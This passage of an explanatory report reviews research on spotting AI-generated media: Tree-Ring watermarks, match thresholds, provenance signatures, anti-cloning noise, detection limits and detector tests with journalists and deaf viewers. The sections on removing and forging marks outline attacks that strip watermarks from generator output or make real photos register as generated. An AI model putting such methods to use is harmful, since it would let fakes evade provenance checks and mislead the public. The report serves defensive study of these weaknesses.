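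The AUROC was 1.000 on unaltered pictures from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and averaged 0.975 across unaltered pictures and six kinds of damage, including compression, blurring and cropping. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the average true positive rate was 69.4%, so the owner would miss about three marked pictures in ten. The best older method in the comparison caught 44.8%.

*Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reports an attempt to reproduce these results. The reproduction matched the original AUROC for unaltered pictures, but after rotation its AUROC was 0.463, against 0.935 in the original. Other model versions and settings did not help. The low figure is close to the 0.486 that Wen and colleagues measured for a random key without rings, so the reproduction may have lost the ring structure. If it did not, the watermark is more fragile than the original tests suggest.

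Only the model's owner can check for a Tree-Ring mark, because the check requires the model. This stops attackers from testing whether they have removed the mark, but newsrooms cannot check a picture either unless the owner offers a checking service. Tree-Ring also supports few distinguishable keys, as *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) points out, so it is better at showing which model made a picture than which customer asked for it.

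None of this research is confirmed to have SaTC funding. Wen and colleagues acknowledge NSF award IIS-2212182 and TRAILS, an NSF institute, along with military and private funders. Another paper, *Attack-Resilient Image Watermarking Using Stable Diffusion* (2024), lists four NSF awards (2338512, 2312396, 2220211 and 2224054), but the programs that funded them are unconfirmed.

### Choosing a match threshold

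Many other watermarks carry a string of bits. The owner extracts a string from a suspect image, compares it with the key and declares a match if enough bits agree. On an unmarked image, each bit should agree by chance about half the time, so the threshold determines the false positive rate.

Of the 256 possible 8-bit strings, only one matches a given 8-bit key in all eight places, so a threshold of eight matches gives a false positive rate of 1/256, or 0.4%. Eight more strings match in exactly seven places and 28 in exactly six. Lowering the threshold to six accepts 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 strings and raises the rate to 14.5%.

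Longer keys make errors much rarer. With 64 bits, a threshold of 48 still allows a quarter of the bits to be damaged, but an unmarked image passes only about once in 26,000 tries. Much of that gain disappears if a company gives every customer a different key and checks each image against all of them. With 10,000 random keys, about a third of unmarked images would match some customer's key by accident, so accusing an individual requires a stricter threshold or a longer key.

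*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that set their threshold to meet a target false positive rate. Treating each bit from an unmarked image as a coin toss gives only a first estimate of that threshold, since real images may not produce random bits. An owner should also test the threshold on a large set of unmarked images.

### Removing and forging marks

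An attacker can make the choice of threshold much harder. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a limit for watermarks that change an image very little. The theorem covers images that someone has obscured with random noise and then cleaned. The noise hides some of the difference between marked and unmarked images, and cleaning cannot bring it back. Let e₀ be the share of marked images that a detector then misses, and e₁ the share of unmarked images, treated in the same way, that it wrongly reports as marked. Then:

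e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − erf( W√a / (2√(2(1 − a))) )

W measures how far marked images are from unmarked ones, and a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The function erf is 0 at zero and rises toward 1 as its input grows. When the mark is faint or the noise is heavy, the right-hand side is close to 1, and a detector could do that well by guessing. If the right-hand side is 0.8, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked images as marked must miss at least 79% of marked ones.

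In tests on 100 images and their watermarked copies, the treatment cut the AUROC of some faint watermarks below 0.65. It hid watermarks but did not consistently make unmarked images look marked. A separate forgery attack made real photos register as watermarked and reduced the performance of every method tested. Someone could use this attack to pass off an obscene photo as the output of a company's generator.

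The theorem is almost no help in judging Tree-Ring, because Tree-Ring's marked pictures differ greatly from unmarked ones. Viewers cannot see Tree-Ring's marks, although Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* described marks in this class as visible. Saberi and colleagues defeated Tree-Ring with another attack, which needed no access to the detector. Changing color values by at most 2 steps on a 255-step scale reduced Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14. StegaStamp, a watermark that makes larger changes, resisted the attack until the limit was 12 steps, which may leave visible flaws.

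The team concluded that a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible". Soheil Feizi, one of its members, went further and told Tech Brew that an unreliable watermark "provides zero information". That is too strong, because a mark is still evidence where nobody has much reason to forge one, even though its absence proves little. The paper has no established link to SaTC.

A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a major AI conference, tested how well skilled attackers could remove watermarks from images. It drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, according to *A technical report on "erasing the invisible"*. On average, the top five teams in each of the two tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of images while keeping picture quality high. TRAILS's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* explains that contestants in one track knew which watermark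 each image carried and those in the other did not. Keeping the method secret therefore gave little protection. The technical report credits award 2229885, which belongs to TRAILS, not SaTC.

The 89% figure is for a handful of the best teams. A live leaderboard showed them how well each attempt had worked, and a real attacker might not have that feedback. This supports Wen and colleagues' argument for keeping the detector private. Their argument is weaker for the Maryland attack on Tree-Ring, which worked without such feedback.

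Other designers have proposed changing the marks themselves. *Hidden in the Noise* traces some successful attacks to a consistent difference between marked and unmarked images, which an attacker can estimate from many examples. A better mark would leave no such pattern. Cao and colleagues recommend extra bits, so that a message survives some damage, and cryptographic keys, so that only authorized parties can add or verify a mark. A secret key stops forgers from creating a new mark but may not stop them from copying a valid mark onto another picture. Preventing that would also require the mark to depend on what the picture shows.

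### Signed records of origin

A watermark has to survive changes to a picture, whereas a cryptographic signature is meant to become invalid if anything changes. When someone takes or publishes a photo, software calculates a hash, a short string that depends on every bit of the file, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can recalculate the hash and check it against the signature.

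A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photo of a fake displayed on a screen. A publisher's signature shows that a picture came from that outlet, but doesn't show how the outlet got it.

Caine, McGregor and Bonneau's SaTC project (award 1940679) applies these methods to digital publishing. CPS-VO lists it under both usability and authenticity, which fits because a signature helps only if editors add it and readers understand it. This is SaTC's main project on signed records, but the listing includes no findings, so there is no evidence from it yet on whether readers benefit.

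Shweta Jain of John Jay College began developing the eWitness app in 2016 with Nasir Memon of New York University. John Jay College's *eWitness, John Jay Professor Fight Fake Photos and Video* reports that NSF gave the project $250,000 in 2017 but does not name the program. The app hashes photos and uses a permissioned blockchain, a shared record that only approved members can write to. Jain arranged pilots with two major news organizations and saw police evidence as the biggest market. She predicted that eWitness would be well on its way to becoming the industry standard within two years. By 2025, OpenAI and Meta were backing a different standard, C2PA, according to Cao and colleagues.

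C2PA stores its signed record in a file's metadata, the descriptive information attached to it. If a website strips metadata from uploads, the record is lost, and viewers cannot tell a genuine photo that has lost its signature from a fake that never had one. eWitness keeps its record separately, so the record survives stripping. But if the site also compresses the photo, the new file's hash no longer matches the record, and someone has to produce the original. Meta combines C2PA labels with invisible watermarks. In principle, a watermark that survives compression could lead a viewer back to the signed record.

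### Protective noise for voices and faces

Signatures help people prove that a recording is theirs but don't stop someone from cloning the voice in it. *AntiFake* describes a tool that adds protective noise to a recording before the speaker posts it. The speaker cannot know which generator an attacker will use, so the designers calculated the noise against several models at once, hoping it would also work on others.

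The team tested the tool on five speech generators and reports a protection rate of over 95%, even when the tool had no access to a generator's workings. This rate is presumably the share of cloning attempts that failed to reproduce the speaker's voice. The team also tested usability with 24 people. The paper lists four NSF awards (2238635, 1916926, 2038995 and 2154930), but the NSF programs that funded them are unconfirmed.

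Research at RIT suggests that such protection may not last. Under award 2040209, whose program is also unconfirmed, researchers built IVORY, which uses an image generator to clean protective noise from photos of faces. In one test reported by NSF, the noise cut gender recognition accuracy to 37.8%, and cleaning restored it to 96%. In another, cleaning raised accuracy at recognizing age groups from 2.1% to 52.4%. When the noise was made without knowledge of the recognition software, cleaning raised accuracy by an average of 22.8%. The researchers concluded that noise alone does not fully protect traits such as gender and age.

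The IVORY tests do not show that AntiFake fails, because they used photos instead of recordings and measured whether software could recognize a trait, not whether it could imitate a person. A test of AntiFake against cleaning would be the closest comparison, but NSF's summary of AntiFake mentions none. The attacker also has an advantage in timing, because a speaker has to choose the noise before posting a recording, while an attacker can keep a copy and wait for better cleaning software.

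## Detection in practice and the debate over keeping pace

People judging a clip that has no watermark or signed record must rely on a detector, their own eyes and ears, or what they can learn about the clip's source. In tests from 2025 and 2026, detectors and viewers both missed many fakes, including some that a detector with newer training data could catch. Dan Lin's self-updating detector and Siwei Lyu's project are the only confirmed SaTC research in this section.

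### Journalists with a detector

Matthew Wright's group at RIT and Andrea Hickerson of the University of Mississippi had 24 US journalists work through invented breaking-news stories in a role-play modeled on Dungeons & Dragons. The journalists chose how to check each video and whether to publish, and they could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for newsrooms. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), the journalists tended to start with traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and turned to the detector when they ran short of time or hit another obstacle. They were more thorough with videos that could have a large social or political effect.

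A few participants relied too heavily on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression. Such a match is weak evidence if the detector is unreliable on that kind of video, but it can feel like confirmation and may discourage the phone call that would settle the matter. The study is too small to show how common this over-reliance is, and no real story depended on the outcome. Saniat Sohrawardi, one of the RIT researchers, also ran the exercise in Bangladesh. He found both automation bias (trusting a machine too much) and confirmation bias across the two countries. The Knight Foundation and Wright's NSF award 2040209 funded the US study. The NSF program that made the award is unconfirmed.

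The general public may be more flexible. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* describes a 2025 online experiment in which 400 people adjusted how much they depended on a detector based on its results and the risk they perceived. Such adjustments could still be wrong, because a user who doesn't know the right answer has little basis for judging the detector. Columbia Journalism Review told reporters in *What journalists should know about deepfake detection technology in 2025* that research offers little hope of a tool that can reliably authenticate a recording.

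The RIT team recommended releasing detectors cautiously and training users. Sohrawardi also wanted developers to describe the conditions in which their tools work best and worst, since poor lighting or heavy compression can cause errors. Wright's next project, Varuna, follows this advice. According to NSF's abstract, it will provide explanations of each tool's output and game-based training. RIT puts its share of the $1.5 million project at $1,125,000. This money probably comes from outside SaTC.

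### Viewers with different hearing

In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues from Florida and RIT, including Wright, Patrick Traynor and Kevin Butler, tested whether the ability to spot a fake depends on hearing. The participants were 31 hearing people, 15 who were hard of hearing, 17 who were deaf and 17 with cochlear implants. Each judged 30 clips of people talking, half of them fake. The hearing group was right 88.0% of the time and the other 49 people 76.4%.

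Most of the gap came from real clips. The hearing group wrongly called 11.2% of them fake, against 29.7% for participants with hearing loss. Excessive suspicion is also harmful, because many deaf people depend on video relay services and captioned video for everyday communication. Participants with hearing loss were also wrong in 17.7% of their confident answers, against 7.4% for the hearing group.

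The deaf group identified 41.2% of fakes in which only the voice was false. They also called a third of real clips fake, and the two rates did not differ significantly, so the group probably could not detect these fakes. This result rests on 34 judgments. When the picture was also false, they identified 85.0% of fakes. An attacker who knows that a target reads captions could therefore neglect the voice and concentrate on making the mouth movements convincing. The captions would show the false words but leave out the sounds that might expose them, though Pasternak and colleagues did not test captions.

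The participants knew they were looking for fakes, and the fakes were made with tools available in early 2025, so hearing people probably do worse than 88.0% today. The paper acknowledges the Omidyar Network and NSF awards 2055123, 2206950, 2429835 and 2446321. Award 2206950 probably belongs to the SaTC project on vulnerable people. Award 2429835 is numbered one below the Michigan award for a forensics platform, so it may be RIT's grant for Varuna.

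### Political fakes from social media

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Purdue University tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos posted between 2018 and September 2025. Ten hired annotators judged each item, and specialists in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful ones against fact-checks and other evidence. The collection includes memes and simple edits as well as AI-made fakes. This mix reflects what voters see, but it is difficult for detectors trained only on generated faces. The team used every detector as an ordinary customer would, without retraining it.

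| Kind of detector | Number tested | Best AUROC, images | Best AUROC, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 12 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| From DARPA's Semantic Forensics program | 3 | 0.572 | 0.660 |
| Commercial | 9 for images, 3 for videos | 0.962 | 0.780 |
| General AI models that accept images | 10 | 0.966 | 0.853 |

These are the best scores in each group, but a user could not have known in advance which detector to pick. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score for both images and videos. Kitware's detector from the DARPA program, built to recognize the output of generative adversarial networks, labeled 99.4% of fake images and every fake video as real. Lin and colleagues concluded that detectors only a few years old were largely obsolete.

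Most of the items are fake, so a program that called everything fake would have been right about 86.2% of the images and 81.5% of the videos. All three commercial video tools were less accurate than that. Hive Moderation missed 66% of fake videos despite having the best AUROC of the three. A lower cut-off would have caught more fakes, but users rarely have the labeled examples needed to choose one.

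The collection has very few real items. The paper lists 18 real images and 27 real videos, although its scores are consistent with 32 of each. A detector that makes no mistakes on 32 real images could still have a false positive rate as high as 9%.

The paper acknowledges NSF award IIS-2434967. "IIS" stands for NSF's Information and Intelligent Systems division and does not identify the program. Sustainable Horizons Institute's *SHI Collaboration Profiles* lists a 2024 award to Shu Hu, who supervised the study, from CRII, an NSF scheme for early-career researchers. That may be the same grant, but nothing confirms that it belongs to SaTC.

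### When fakes are rare

A false positive rate of 9% would be unusable on a large platform. Suppose that one clip in 1,000 is fake, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 clips, it will catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 real clips. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, will be right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is:

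pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of clips that are fake, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. Raising T to 100% would still leave the share of alarms that are right at about 2%. For half the alarms to be right, F would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show that a detector's false positive rate is that low, a tester would need to run it on roughly 3,000 real clips without a false alarm.

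Test collections can hide this problem. Florida's prosody detector had an error rate of about 25% on the ASVspoof 2021 data, but 96% of those clips were fake, so almost 99% of its alarms would have been correct. If one clip in 1,000 were fake, the same error rates would make only about 0.3% of its alarms correct. In 2024 Layton, Tucker and others in the Florida group published a critique of deepfake datasets, *SoK: The Good, The Bad, and The Unbalanced*. Pasternak and colleagues cite it for the point that unrealistic artifacts and imbalances in these datasets may inflate reported accuracy. Imbalance does not inflate AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of fakes, but a detector can still get a high AUROC by recognizing an artifact.

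Journalists usually check a clip because it seems suspicious. If half of such clips are fake, 95% of the same detector's alarms will be right. Even on the platform, the detector could help moderators decide what to look at, though it could not justify removing clips automatically. Moderators would review 5,090 clips instead of 100,000 and still see 95 of the 100 fakes.

### A limit on judging a single item

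Better detectors would make fewer errors of both kinds, but there may be a limit to how good they can get. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved one for text that also holds for any other kind of content:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much generated and real content differ. For any property a clip might have, the share of generated clips with that property may differ from the share of real clips with it. TV is the largest such difference across all possible properties. It is 0 if the generator reproduces the full range of real content exactly, and 1 if generated and real content never overlap.

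The proof uses the fact that scoring above a detector's cut-off is itself a property of a clip, so the gap between the true and false positive rates cannot exceed TV. If the false positive rate is x, the true positive rate is at most x + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, so it cannot exceed the area under this limit, which is given by the formula above. If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68.

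The limit applies to a detector that judges one item by its content alone. Detection can improve with outside evidence, such as who posted a clip. It can also improve with a watermark, which raises TV by making generated content differ from real content. The theorem does not establish how large TV is for any actual generator, so the pessimistic case depends on a prediction that generators will improve until TV is small. That may take longer for video than for short texts, because a video contains far more detail that a generator must get right.

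### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one item to judge. They proved that if TV is above zero, it approaches 1 exponentially fast for a batch of independent samples as the batch grows, so reliable detection becomes possible again with enough samples from one source.

Suppose a flaw appears in 60% of generated clips and 40% of real ones, and nothing else distinguishes them, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two is 0.2. Finding the flaw in one clip is only weak evidence that the clip was generated. But among 100 independent clips from one account, about 60 will have the flaw if they are all generated and about 40 if they are all real. A rule that flags any account with more than 50 flawed clips will be wrong less than 3% of the time in either case.

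An account that posts hundreds of clips from one generator offers this kind of evidence. A single video offers much less than its number of frames suggests, because neighboring frames are almost identical and tend to share the same flaws. About three-quarters of the videos in the Purdue collection also last less than a minute. A long phone call is better because it contains many different sounds. Florida's vocal tract detector did better with all of a speaker's sentences than with one. But a scammer may need only a sentence or two, and a forger can insert a few cloned words into a genuine recording.

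The reply also assumes an ideal detector, which compares the probability that the generator would produce the batch with the probability that the real world would. Nobody can calculate those probabilities for video. An actual detector that relies on the wrong trace will make the same mistake on every clip, and a larger batch will only increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

### Tests on current generators

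The latest test suggests that detectors are still well short of the theoretical limit. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of a single person speaking and made 2,420 fake ones with seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1. All the clips were silent, five seconds long and at the same resolution. The team ran nine published detectors already trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. The best had an AUROC of 0.697, down from 0.899 on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces. Another fell from 0.943 to 0.498, no better than guessing.

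Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector with fakes from one open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUROC on Veo 3.1 rose from 0.766 to 0.956, although the training data included no Veo clips. Its AUROC reached at least 0.931 on two other commercial generators but stayed near 0.70 on a third, Kling 3.0. But fakes from a second open generator barely changed the average across all generators, and fakes from a third lowered it.

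Under Sadasivan's formula, an AUROC of 0.956 requires a TV of at least 0.70. Veo's clips therefore still differed greatly from the real ones, but the older detectors had not learned to detect those differences. Some of the difference may come from how the real clips were compressed before the team took them from existing collections.

Human viewers, mostly students at technical universities, recognized 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They and the detectors often failed on different generators. When LTX 2.3 generated clips from a real image, viewers called only 25.2% of them fake, about the same as for real footage, but three of the original detectors had AUROCs of 0.795 or more. Viewers recognized 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 as fake, but no original detector scored above 0.665 on them. Traynor had doubted in 2024 that people and detectors complement each other.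 These results are a reason to test people and detectors together, which the DF26 team did not do.

Sharing a video may make detection even harder. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 16,056 generated clips of wars, disasters and other crises. AI models trained specifically to detect generated video caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes before simulated social media sharing and 1.4% afterward. The Purdue team found that extra compression and blurring made little difference, probably because its clips had already been through social media.

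### How researchers propose to keep up

Dan Lin's SaTC project at Vanderbilt University is based on continual updating. In 2025, Lin and colleagues at Purdue called continuous updates indispensable and suggested that regular maintenance partly explains why paid tools did better than free ones. The DF26 retraining supports this approach, but it also shows that an update can fail if it uses the wrong examples. Updating also needs steady funding, which a grant with an end date does not provide, even if it runs to term.

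Others want to combine detection with provenance. Lyu has argued that closer inspection of pixels will no longer be enough. Pasternak and colleagues, including Traynor, Butler and Wright, wrote in 2026 that detection would be an incomplete defense even if everyone used it. They want signed records to cover captions and sign-language interpretation as well as the original video, so that deaf viewers can check that what they receive comes from the source. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that newsrooms combine provenance with detector scores and research into who first posted a clip. The Purdue team warned that labels can backfire if viewers assume unlabeled content is trustworthy.

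A third group of proposals relies on people to check a clip's source and context. Pasternak and colleagues advise viewers to contact the apparent sender through a channel they already know, consider whether the request fits past dealings, and look for corroboration before they act. Sohrawardi argued similarly in 2024 that journalists could verify any piece of information from its context without a detector, but that "it will just take longer." This advice remains mostly sound as generators improve, because it does not depend on people seeing or hearing flaws in the clip. The extra time is a serious problem for a newsroom on deadline, or for someone on the phone with a caller who sounds like a relative in trouble.
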